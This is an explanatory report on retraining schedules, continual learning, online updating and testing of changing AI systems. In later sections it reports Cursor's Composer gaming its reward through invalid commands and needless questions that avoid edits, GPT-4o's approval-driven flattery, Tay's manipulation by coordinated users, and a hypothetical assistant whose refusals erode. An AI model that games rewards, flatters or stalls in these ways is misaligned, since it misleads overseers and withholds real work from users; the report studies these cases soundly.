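Changing a fact in the weights can have side effects. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote every training example of an invented fact to give a new answer. The models stopped producing the old answer, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they confirmed both. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that updating one fact turned correct answers about connected facts into wrong ones, up to five links away. Deleting a document has no such side effects, although it cannot undo a payment that an agent has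 already made because of that document.

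## Periodic retraining and how often to do it

Adding text to a model's input cannot make up for every outdated parameter. A bank's model for detecting card fraud, for example, can't process a written warning about a new kind of theft. Developers usually retrain such models periodically, so someone has to decide how outdated a model may become before replacing it is worth the cost.

### The retraining cycle

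The bank could start each retraining cycle on the first of every month, when recent payments look different from the training data, or when the model's error rate passes a limit. The error rate is closest to what the bank cares about, but measuring it requires knowing which payments were fraudulent, and customers may take weeks to report them. A change in the inputs is visible immediately but may be harmless. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) found that 190 of the 428 features in a public collection of 590,000 transactions had shifted between the earlier and later halves, yet performance did not consistently fall.

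The bank then selects its training data. Recent payments show current fraud, while older ones include rare kinds that may return. The bank can train the model from scratch, which avoids carrying over errors from the old parameters, or continue from the last version, which takes less computation but may make the model worse at detecting fraud it previously caught.

Next, the bank runs the old and new versions on the same payments, which neither saw in training. The test should include older cases as well as recent ones, because the new version can do better on average and still get some payments wrong that the old version got right.

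A staged release then sends a small share of live requests to the new version. Suppose the old version gets 5% of requests wrong and the new one 6%. With 1,000 requests each, the measured difference typically varies by about one percentage point by chance, so the bank could easily miss the decline in accuracy. With 10,000 each, it varies by only about 0.3 points, which makes the decline easy to detect.

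If the new version does worse, the bank rolls back to the old one, provided it has kept that version and everything it needs to run. The old version will still be out of date, though. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model's answers overly flattering (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

### How much of the past to use

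Older data reduce the effect of chance but describe a world that has since changed. Suppose a shop estimates the current demand for a product by averaging sales over the last n days. Each day's sales vary randomly around the true demand with variance s², and the true demand moves by d a day in one direction. The average reflects demand about n/2 days ago, so it lags by about dn/2. Its squared error is therefore about

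(dn/2)² + s²/n

The first term comes from drift and the second from chance. Their sum is lowest at

n = (2s²/d²)^(1/3)

With s = 1 and d = 0.01, the best window is about 27 days.

| Days averaged | Error from drift | Error from chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| 27 | 0.018 | 0.037 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.010 | 0.260 |

In this example, 100 days of data give a worse estimate than five days. If demand drifted one-eighth as fast, the best window would be four times as long.

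In *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019) find the same trade-off in a harder problem, where a system chooses an action, such as a price, and sees only the result of that choice. Their bound on the error also has a drift part that grows with the window and a noise part that shrinks, and the best window depends on the speed of drift in the same way. A developer who doesn't know that speed can use their second method, which tries different window lengths in successive blocks of time and favours those that have produced better results.

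A single window of recent data suits steady drift better than recurring change. A shop preparing for Christmas may learn more from last December's data than from this October's, so it should keep older data and give the model the date as an input.

### How often to retrain

Suppose the bank's model loses nothing on the day of its release, and that its daily loss then grows by c dollars each day. If the bank retrains every T days at a cost of R, its average daily cost is

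cT/2 + R/T

The first term is the average loss from staleness, and the second spreads the cost of retraining over the interval. The sum is lowest at

T = √(2R/c)

With c = $200 and R = $40,000, the best interval is 20 days, which costs $4,000 a day. Retraining every 10 or 40 days would cost $5,000 a day, so a rough estimate of the interval is good enough.

After 20 days the accumulated loss is also $40,000, the same as the cost of retraining. The bank could therefore drop the schedule and retrain whenever the loss since the last release reaches R, which would automatically shorten the interval if fraudsters changed their methods faster. In *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Katz (2026) proposes a related rule of retraining when the expected cost of a stale model exceeds the cost of intervening. Katz calls the gap between the frozen model and a continuously updated one "learning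 debt". For losses that don't grow steadily, *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the plan as a yes-or-no decision at every step and adds up the resulting costs.

Both numbers in the formula are easy to misjudge. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) counts validation, governance and disruption to users as costs of retraining, along with computing. If computing made up $10,000 of the bank's $40,000 retraining cost and the bank counted only that, it would retrain every 10 days and spend $1,000 a day more than necessary.

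The harm from a stale model depends on which inputs it receives as well as on how wrong it has become. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) therefore measures this harm by the expected loss on the queries people actually make. If a bank's model makes new errors only on a type of payment that customers rarely use, retraining it helps little.

In some businesses, retraining less often barely reduces accuracy. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten models on retail sales, including daily sales of products at Walmart, with schedules ranging from constant retraining to none. Less frequent retraining kept the forecasts about as accurate and reduced computing costs. These models learned from thousands of products at once, which may make them less sensitive to recent changes in any one product. *Analyzing the retraining frequency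 of global forecasting models* (2025) reports that retraining less often could cut computing by up to 75% and that it made forecasts more stable, which helps a shop that plans its orders around them. Less frequent retraining may do more harm in fraud detection, because thieves deliberately look for what a model misses.

### Fixed schedules compared with alarms

In Dasari's experiments, retraining on a fixed schedule usually worked better than retraining only when an alarm signalled a change. Each simulated run contained 10,000 examples, and the right answers began to change halfway through. The model stayed frozen between retrainings, and each method could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times. The table gives the average accuracy after the change began.

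| Trigger | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Limit on the error rate | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Statistical drift detector | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error limit often triggered retraining in response to random noise. When retraining was quick, it triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change and none afterwards. The drift detector tended to miss gradual change because it responded only to a sharp contrast between older and newer errors, which gradual change doesn't produce. The alarms did better on recurring change, where they outperformed the schedule, but that difference could be due to chance.

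The fixed budget partly explains these results. A bank that has wasted a retraining on a false alarm can usually add another, but the simulation did not allow this. Dasari also used a simple linear model and assumed that the correct answers arrived immediately. With real delays, an error-based trigger would react even later.

Slow training can also make a system miss scheduled retrainings. In one set of runs, retraining was scheduled every 500 steps, but training and releasing a model took 520. Each retraining was still under way when the next was due, so the system skipped every other one. A team that plans weekly releases must be able to train, test and release a model within a week.

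Two other studies reach different conclusions about whether better alarms would outperform a fixed schedule. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set its criterion for success in advance and found that a reactive method did not improve on periodic retraining, costing more under two types of drift and less under one. When drift damaged the model, the cheapest remedy was often to adjust the threshold for acting on its scores, without retraining. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that a cautious method that learned when to retrain beat simpler rules, including a fixed schedule with the same number of retrainings, even when labels arrived late. A fixed schedule is therefore a reasonable default, and anyone who proposes an alarm should test it against a schedule that costs the same.

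### Why no method can always keep up

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, work out how well any method can follow a changing environment. At each step t the method chooses an action x, such as a price, and pays a cost f_t(x) that it learns about only through noisy feedback. The cost function can change from one step to the next. Their "variation budget" V limits the total change over T steps:

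Σ max_x |f_t(x) − f_{t−1}(x)| ≤ V

Each term is the largest change in any action's cost between two steps. The budget allows a few large changes or many small ones.

Performance here is measured by "regret", the total extra cost compared with taking the best action at every step. This is a harder standard than comparing with the best single action. Suppose the cost is x² for the first half of the time and x² − 2x for the second. The best action moves from 0 to 1. The best single action is 0.5, which costs 0.25 more than the best action at every step, so even a method that used 0.5 from the start would have regret that grows with the number of steps.

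Their solution is to take a method that learns well when nothing changes and restart it every Δ steps. If its regret within one batch, compared with the best single action for that batch, is G(Δ), the total regret is at most

(T/Δ) × G(Δ) + 2ΔV

when the batches divide the time evenly. Frequent restarts raise the first term, because the method keeps having to learn afresh. Rare restarts raise the second, because a single action becomes a poor fit as conditions change. Taking G(Δ) = √Δ as an illustration gives these results:

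| Steps (T) | Total change (V) | Best restart interval (Δ) | Limit on average regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 100 | 0.15 |
| 32,000 | 1 | 400 | 0.075 |
| 32,000 | 8 | 100 | 0.15 |

The average regret falls with time when the total change stays at 1, but stays constant when the total change grows in proportion to time, as in the last row. Besbes and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the second outcome. For a broad class of problems, they also prove that no method can guarantee a total regret lower than a constant times V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Restarting achieves the same rate, so it is optimal apart from the constant.

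Suppose a coin toss decides every ten days whether a high or a low price is slightly better, and ten days of noisy sales are too few to tell which. A seller starts each period knowing no more than at the start of the last one, and so loses about the same amount each time. Learning after every sale would not help, because the seller still wouldn't have enough data before the next toss.

The result describes a lasting gap rather than instability. In the last row of the table, the average regret stays at or below 0.15 however long the process runs, which a business might accept. The limit applies to the worst case, so it doesn't rule out keeping up with predictable changes such as the tides.

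Choosing the restart interval requires knowing V in advance, which developers rarely do. Wang (2022), in *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback*, points out that a wrong value can make regret grow in proportion to time again. Wang's method avoids this problem by scheduling copies of a learning algorithm over short and long periods and restarting when tests on their results suggest that the environment has changed.

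### Catastrophic forgetting and rehearsal

Restarting training makes sense when the old data have become useless. A language model, however, must learn about a new government without losing its grammar or knowledge of history. Training only on new data can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skills, because the same parameters are used for both old and new cases.

The mail filter described earlier shows how this happens. It gives "prize" +2 and "agenda" −3, and junks any message that scores above zero. A message about the agenda of a prize committee scores −1 and correctly reaches the inbox. Then fraudsters start sending messages with the words "agenda" and "crypto", which score −3 because the filter gives "crypto" 0. Training the filter on only these new messages until they score +1 raises both words equally, to −1 for "agenda" and +2 for "crypto". The filter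 now catches the fraud, but it also junks the prize committee's message, which now scores +1, even though none of the new training messages contained the word "prize".

Rehearsal prevents this by mixing old examples with the new ones. If the training data also include the committee's messages, the filter's numbers have to suit both, such as −3 for "agenda" and +4 for "crypto". Developers must store the old data and use computing time to train on them. They must also remove or correct examples whose answers have changed, or retraining will reinforce outdated facts.

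### Training language models on newer text

Continued pretraining means resuming a language model's original kind of training on newer text. Öncel and colleagues did this with six models from three families, OLMo 2, Llama and Gemma. The models gained some knowledge of recent events on average, but many individual answers changed in both directions. This table gives the share of true-or-false questions on which one model from each family changed its answer.

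| Model | Before cutoff: wrong to right | Before cutoff: right to wrong | After cutoff: wrong to right | After cutoff: right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 26.0% | 9.3% | 25.3% | 13.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.7% | 13.1% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 8.5% | 16.0% | 14.2% |

Across all the experiments, the models lost roughly 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. Some of these changes may come from guessing, since a model that doesn't know an answer can easily switch between "true" and "false". On multiple-choice questions about events after the cutoff, where lucky guesses are rarer, the six models lost 1% to 8% of answers and gained 2% to 12%.

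The models mostly kept their general abilities, though the OLMo models, which absorbed the most news, lost up to 0.06 on a test of common sense. The Llama models generally absorbed less. Öncel and colleagues suspect that models already trained on a lot of text for their size can absorb less new text, but the families also differ in design and data.

The new training data contained much old material because web crawls revisit pages collected before. Only about 30% to 40% of the addresses in these crawls were new. The models were therefore trained again on old text, though nobody had planned it, and the researchers think this is the main reason the models improved on questions about earlier events. To confirm this, they would need training data with no old pages, which they consider infeasible to assemble because most developers don't publish what their models trained on. If a company retrained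 a model only on this month's news, the data would repeat little old text and the model might forget much more.

Very small training steps taught the models little, while the largest made them forget at least as much as they learned. A carefully filtered set of 6 billion tokens (pieces of words) worked about as well as a broader set of 40 billion for two of the three models compared, and most of the improvement came in the first third of training. That favours short, regular updates. However, the experiments updated each model only once, and small losses could add up over many updates.

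A technique called LoRA makes such an update easier to undo. It keeps the original weights fixed, trains small additional matrices, and adds their product to the original weights. Developers can restore the old model by removing this addition. LoRA matched ordinary continued pretraining when the matrices were large enough, and it saved memory but not time.

### Weekly retraining in WeChat's search engine

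WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, has a search engine that covers billions of documents. Its developers used to wait about a month between updates to the model that matches queries with documents. In *WeSearch*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a replacement that they can retrain every week, or every day if necessary.

Each round of retraining starts from the previous version of the model. The training data combine recent queries, documents and user feedback with selected older examples. The recent data train the model on new topics and habits, while the older examples help preserve what it learned about rare queries. This method, called rehearsal, takes less compute than training on the whole history again.

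The system can add new articles before the next version of the model is ready. The current model turns each article into a list of numbers, and the software assigns it to the nearest of many existing groups of documents. People can find the article within minutes, although no parameter has changed.

A new version of the model would give the same article a different list of numbers, so the old index would no longer match the model. The developers recompute the index, check it together with the model and release both at once. Before the full release, they compared the new design with the old system in one-week trials on three collections of documents, followed by a one-month trial.

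In the one-month trial, users clicked on 2.27% more articles each, and the cost of computing for retrieval fell by 41%. These figures reflect the whole redesign, so they don't show how much weekly retraining contributed. Some of the training data come from clicks, so each version learns partly from what earlier versions displayed.

### What users lose when a version is replaced

A new version can be better on average and still fail at the task a particular person used the old one for. If an update corrects ten answers and breaks six, the developer measures a net gain of four, but a user who relied on one of the six is worse off. Users may also have adapted their prompts and working habits to the old version's quirks.

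Users protested strongly when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI restored the old model within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 after about two weeks' notice. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days of the protest. In about 13% of them, users described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, and in 27% they expressed attachment to it as a companion. One person who used it as a creative partner called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Others objected mainly to having no choice.

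The posts came from only 381 accounts and all carried the protest's hashtag, so they show what protesters valued but not how common their views were. Wu collected 61,846 posts over eight months and found similar reasons for wanting to keep the model, but those posts also used the hashtag. Wu concludes that a technical successor may not replace what long-term users valued.

It is also hard to weigh the loss to users who are attached to an older model. OpenAI described a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so the company saw a risk in something some users wanted to keep. Restoring the old behaviour for everyone would have brought back that risk.

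Developers can reduce the disruption by giving longer notice and letting people use both versions for a while. Companies that build software on a model can often choose a dated copy that stays fixed, but not every version has one. When Wu wrote, the newest dated copy of GPT-4o was from November 2024, and OpenAI had never published a dated copy of the later version that ChatGPT users knew. Keeping old versions available costs money and leaves their known faults in use.

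The bank's R includes disruption to users. If that disruption raised the cost of each release from $40,000 to $160,000, the best interval would double to 40 days. If the bank let customers who depended on the old version keep it for a while, it would avoid much of that added cost and could release new versions nearly as often as before.

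## Systems that learn while in use

A system can learn from each new outcome, or from small batches of outcomes, while people are using it, rather than waiting for the next scheduled retraining. Advertising and music services run online-updating systems at large scale. Language models are harder to update this way because learning new facts tends to make them forget old ones, and users' reactions are an unreliable measure of quality.

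### How an online update works

Suppose a website wants to know how likely visitors are to click on an advertisement. Its model holds a single number, m, currently 2%. Each time the advertisement appears, the system takes four steps:

1. It predicts a click with probability m.
2. It observes the outcome y, which is 1 for a click and 0 for no click.
3. It computes the error, y − m.
4. It adjusts the number:

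new m = m + η(y − m)

The constant η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, a click raises the estimate from 2% to 2.98%, and a view without a click lowers it to 1.98%. If the true click rate is 2%, the rare large rises and the frequent small falls balance out. A neural network does the same with millions or billions of parameters, moving each in the direction that would have reduced the error.

The learning rate also determines how fast the system forgets. Every update multiplies the weight of all earlier outcomes by 1 − η, so an outcome from k updates ago has weight η(1 − η)^k. The last column of this table shows how far the estimate typically strays by chance when the true rate stays at 2%.

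| Learning rate | Updates until an outcome's influence halves | Typical chance error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 0.3 |
| 0.0001 | 6,931 | 0.1 |

A high learning rate follows change quickly but overreacts to random variation, the same trade-off as in choosing how many days of sales to average. If the learning rate instead shrinks as 1/t, where t counts the updates, m becomes the plain average of all outcomes. This gives old outcomes as much weight as new ones, which is suitable when conditions don't change.

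### Why it works for advertising and recommendation

To estimate a 2% click rate to within about 0.1 points, a website needs thousands of outcomes. A popular advertisement can collect them within minutes, because most clicks come within seconds and cost nothing to record. A hospital that predicts five-year survival has to wait five years for each outcome. Mistakes also do little harm in advertising, where a bad prediction wastes one space on a page.

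ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, published one of the best-known designs. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system that first trains on stored data and then keeps training after release. The system records the input data it used for each recommendation and matches it by request number to the user's later action. Training machines use the matched pairs to update the model, then send the new parameters to the machines that serve users.

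Most of the model's parameters are in tables with a row for each user and each item. Every minute or so, the system sends only the rows that have changed. If 100,000 rows change in a minute, the update is about 400 megabytes, whereas the whole model is several terabytes. The remaining parameters change slowly, so the system sends them once a day.

Separate rows probably also limit forgetting, because one person's click mostly changes the rows for that person and that item. Language models have little such separation.

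Liu and colleagues tested different update intervals on a public advertising dataset. They measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked advertisement above a randomly chosen unclicked one. A model that stayed frozen for the two test days scored about 79.4%. Updating every five hours raised the score to 79.66%, every hour to 79.78%, and every half hour to 79.80%. Updating every five hours was therefore enough to get most of the gain.

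In a week-long test on live advertisements, online training improved on batch training by 14% to 18% every day. Liu and colleagues don't say how old the batch-trained model was, so it is unclear why this gain was so much larger.

More recent systems have tried to shorten the delay further. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the delay to moving the parameters rather than training them. At ByteDance, more than 10% of the table entries can change in ten minutes, but sending 10% of a 200-terabyte model over an ordinary data-centre network takes over 26 minutes. Yu and colleagues therefore train small additional matrices, as in LoRA, on the serving machines, whose processors were at most about 20% busy. This improved accuracy by 0.04% to 0.24% over methods that send partial updates.

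The music service Yandex Music describes its own system in *Sona Technical Report* (2026). New parameters reach users every ten minutes, and a typical listening event takes 45 minutes to affect the model, including 15 minutes spent waiting to see what the listener does next. The system discards sessions from suspected bots. It also discards sessions served by models under evaluation, so that those models don't influence the training data.

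In a live test on smart speakers, Sona increased listening time by 6.3% over the previous system. It also replaced a chain of models with a single one, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from online learning.

Some parts of a system don't need frequent updates. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) compares the effects of out-of-date summaries of users' histories with those of an out-of-date model. The summaries lost quality slowly, so the developers refresh them after a click and otherwise once a week. A six-month-old version of the model lost much more, 3.40 points of its gain.

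### When the outcome arrives late

Sales are harder to learn from than clicks, because a customer may buy days after seeing an advertisement and then buy again. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction*, studied 7.16 million clicks that led to purchases on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. They wanted to predict how much each customer would spend in the week after the click. On average, immediate purchases made up only 40% of that week's spending, and purchases within the first day made up just over 60%.

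A developer can wait a week for the full amount a customer spends or train immediately on the part that has arrived. In one test, a model that learned from each purchase immediately ranked customers better (AUC 0.8165) than one that updated daily but waited for complete figures (0.8055). However, a model that treats the first 40% of spending as the final amount will underestimate the total, so advertisers will bid too little.

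One solution is to estimate the final amount from the part that has arrived. If early purchases usually make up 40% of the total, a customer who spends $20 straight away will probably spend about $50 in the week. Taobao's researchers use a learned version of this correction, and adjust the model again when the week ends and the true total is known. They also train separate parts of the model for customers who buy once and those who buy repeatedly. Together, these changes improved accuracy by 2.19% over existing methods.

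### Code assistants trained on users' reactions

The code editor Cursor applies a similar method to language models. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. The model handles over 400 million requests a day (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*), so Cursor can collect reactions almost as fast as an advertising company collects clicks.

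Cursor trains Tab by reinforcement learning. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The reward used in practice also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other parts of the code.

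This kind of training needs examples produced by the current version of the model, and each update makes the existing examples slightly out of date. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can collect data for the next update. In September 2025 a full cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The cycle is this short because the training method requires current examples, so its length is not evidence that programming itself changes every two hours.

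The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main benefit was that they saw fewer bad ones.

Cursor has also applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights and runs a set of tests. It releases the new version if the tests show no significant decline. This testing stage makes the process closer to very frequent periodic retraining than to an advertising system that updates continuously.

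In live comparisons using Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor gives no margin of error for these figures. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company has since released Composer 2 and 2.5, so these results are for an older model.

The rewards also produced two unwanted behaviors in Composer. One was issuing invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor originally discarded examples that contained an invalid command, so Composer avoided the lower reward it would have received for an ordinary failure. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

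The other habit was harder to detect. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid a penalty by asking the user a question instead of making a risky edit. Asking is often appropriate, but the reward didn't limit how often Composer did it, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

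Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users judge the results, because people who need working code will complain. User complaints do protect against invalid commands and needless questions, which users dislike, but much less against unhelpful behaviour they enjoy, such as flattery.

### Teaching a language model facts one at a time

Cursor's method improves how a model behaves, which is a different problem from putting new facts into its weights. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence on the second problem. It reports the twenty-fact experiment mentioned earlier. The facts were invented, and most contradicted common knowledge. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C.

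The researchers taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model all twenty facts, then asked it about the first nineteen. Some questions required only recall, while others required the model to apply a fact, such as working out whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen without melting. An answer counted as correct only if it reached the right conclusion.

| Training for each fact | Correct answers about the first 19 facts |
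|---|---|
| One statement, repeated in two formats | 1% |
| Fixed answers written by a copy of the model that could see the fact | 13% |
| The model's own answers, corrected by a copy that could see the fact | 27% to 31% |
| 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions and consequences | 46% |

Even the best method lost more than half the answers. The updated model correctly answered 45.6% of the questions that required using a fact when it relied on its weights, and 77.4% when the researchers put the fact in its prompt. Retrieval would therefore have worked much better than training in this test, provided it found the right fact.

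A follow-up experiment separately varied how the model was trained on one original fact and on ten later ones. Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the original by about 38 percentage points, while using them for the original made no clear difference. Repeating a single sentence may damage earlier facts more than varied examples do because it changes the weights more, but the experiment did not control for the size of the change.

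O'Neill and colleagues examined facts taught by repetition for which the model answered every question wrongly. For a typical fact in this group, the model retained 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to the original statement. About two-thirds of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. The model may therefore have lost access to the older facts while keeping some trace of them, although the researchers did not show that anyone could recover them.

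The updates also harmed abilities unrelated to the facts. Teaching twenty facts with varied examples lowered the average score on a short test of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions from 81.0% to 62.3%. The test had only 100 questions, and a larger model trained on facts that fit its existing knowledge might do better. Still, this is a large loss for adding twenty facts that would fit on one page of a prompt.

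### Retaining old facts through rehearsal

O'Neill and colleagues did not mix old facts into the training for new ones. This kind of rehearsal improved retention in *In-Cell Learning*, the design that writes knowledge into the gaps left by rounding a model's weights. After five later updates, the model retained 84.8% of the first batch of facts with rehearsal and 19.3% without it.

But even with rehearsal, learning facts in sequence worked less well than learning them all together. A model trained on 3,000 facts at once recalled 61.2% of them. Training in sequence achieved about half that with rehearsal and about a fifth without it.

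The gaps also fill up, because each update uses some of the space that earlier updates left. In the smaller models, the gaps could hold a total of about 2.3 to 3.4 times what the first update stored. The operator can make room by rounding the weights again, but this creates a new model file.

In two runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers combined rehearsal with fresh rounding after every second update. The model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier batch, but its ability to learn declined, a problem called loss of plasticity. In one run, recall of a batch just after training fell from 0.76 to 0.38 over six batches. The model also lost 13.7 points on one test of common sense, more than half of them after the first batch.

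Another problem with an endless stream of data is that the store of old examples keeps growing. Pakdamansavoji, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training*, compress past data into a few artificial examples. They choose each example's text so that training on it would change the model in nearly the same direction as training on the real data. When new data arrives, they combine it with the existing examples and compress the result to the same size, so the compute needed for each step stays constant.

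This method beat the best memory made of real examples by an average of 6.6 percentage points over the stream. The tests used a model with 1.3 billion parameters to sort film reviews and tweets into categories, a much easier task than keeping an assistant's general knowledge up to date.

### Parts that update at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (2025), by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google Research, proposes changing the model's design so that learning and forgetting happen at several speeds. When an ordinary language model is in use, the information it computes from the current text changes with every word, while its weights never change. Nested Learning adds blocks of weights that change at speeds in between.

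For example, one block might update every 100 tokens, a second every 10,000 and a third every million. Each block collects corrections over its interval and applies them together. The fast block can adapt to the subject of the current conversation, while the slow one holds knowledge that has been useful for much longer. If a new subject overwrites the fast block, the slower blocks still hold most of the old knowledge. This makes forgetting more gradual but does not prevent it, because even the slowest block that updates eventually changes.

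The researchers built a test model called Hope, which also learns part of its own updating rule. In Google's tests of models with up to about 1.3 billion parameters, Hope predicted text better than standard transformers and other recent designs of similar size. It also did well at finding details in long documents. A longer version of the paper added tests of continual learning, with promising results.

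These results come from Google's own researchers and from models much smaller than those behind leading assistants. They don't show that a commercial assistant could learn from millions of users for months without losing skills or picking up false information.

### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the personality of a teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It was supposed to get better at conversation by talking to people. Within hours, users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. The company said a small group had coordinated an attack that exploited a weakness Microsoft had failed to anticipate.

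A small group can do this to any system that learns from whoever writes to it. With the update rule above and a learning rate of 0.001, 693 coordinated messages in a row would move the estimate halfway to the attackers' target value. Recommendation systems face similar attacks, which is one reason Yandex filters out bots before training.

Tay is weaker evidence about changing a model's weights than people often assume. Some of its worst posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user told it to, which involves no learning. Microsoft never published a full technical account, so outsiders can't tell how many of the other posts came from updated parameters, stored phrases or ordinary replies to hostile messages. Tay does show that testing a chatbot with friendly users is poor preparation for releasing it to hostile ones.

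### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, though no attackers were involved. Users posted examples of the model praising obviously bad ideas and agreeing with whatever they said, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after the release.

OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

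Suppose a model is trained on user approval, and 60% of users approve when it points out a flaw in their business plan, while 70% approve when it calls the plan brilliant. The training then favours praise, even though the criticism would save some of those users a lot of money. This can happen without any user having bad intent. Collecting more ratings would not fix the problem, because they measure approval, not usefulness.

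The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release. It later acknowledged that this was the wrong decision.

This was a batch update. OpenAI trained the new version offline, and its weights stayed fixed after release, so continuous learning did not cause the failure. Fixed versions also made the failure easier to repair, because OpenAI could restore a complete earlier model.

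A model that updates every five hours could drift towards flattery in much smaller steps. If each update added 0.2 percentage points to the share of flattering answers, that share would rise by nearly 30 points in a month. A test that only compared each version with the previous one might miss the change.

### Whether any leading assistant learns continuously

As of late 2026, there is no public evidence that any leading general-purpose assistant continuously changes its weights while people use it. In January, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reached the same conclusion about the most advanced models. Jain wrote in 2025 that most providers other than Cursor trained on fixed datasets and released a new model every few months, though Cursor had an interest in making its approach look unusual.

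The hourly measurements by Chauvin and colleagues are also consistent with most models not learning while in use. Continuous learning would have kept shifting the models' probabilities, but most of the access points showed no change in over four months. They measured access for software developers, so a company could in principle handle its consumer app differently.

Assistants with frozen weights can seem to learn because they store notes and search the web. Among publicly used systems, Cursor's models come closest to learning while in use, but they do a narrower job than general assistants. New weights for Composer, one of these models, also go through tests before each release.

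Several obstacles help explain why general assistants do not learn while in use. An advertiser learns within seconds whether someone clicked an ad, but a user who asks an assistant for medical or financial advice may not find out for years whether it was good. Teaching a model new facts still damages its knowledge of old ones, and once its weights change, earlier safety tests no longer describe the system in use.

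The developer must also choose between updating one shared model and updating separate weights for each user. If all users share one model, an attack by a few can affect everyone, and a secret that one person mentions might turn up in another's answer. Giving each user a small set of weights, as LoRA allows, would contain both problems. But each set would then be trained on only one person's feedback, which may be too little to distinguish a real preference from chance, and the developer would have millions of slightly different models to check.

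## Testing and regulating systems that keep changing

A safety test of a frozen model applies to the model people use, because the developer releases the same weights that the testers examined. If a model keeps learning after release, the test applies only to an earlier version. How much this matters depends on how much updates cause unintended changes in behaviour, and on how much a frozen system's behaviour changes without updates.

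### How a test result expires

A government institute might test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon by having experts question the model, measure how much dangerous information it provides and write a report. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that such a report has a "half-life" if the model keeps learning, because every conversation can change what the model knows and does.

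Its example is CodeBot, a hypothetical coding assistant that updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware and gives only limited help with exploiting known security holes. Over the next six months, security researchers with good reasons to discuss such holes talk to CodeBot, and it becomes better at exploiting them, a change called capability drift.

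Updating can also weaken CodeBot's refusals. Some users object to a refusal by saying that they test security for a living, and many of them are telling the truth. A model that learns from user satisfaction will therefore refuse less often. Users who lied are also satisfied when it helps them, so their feedback doesn't train it to refuse them.

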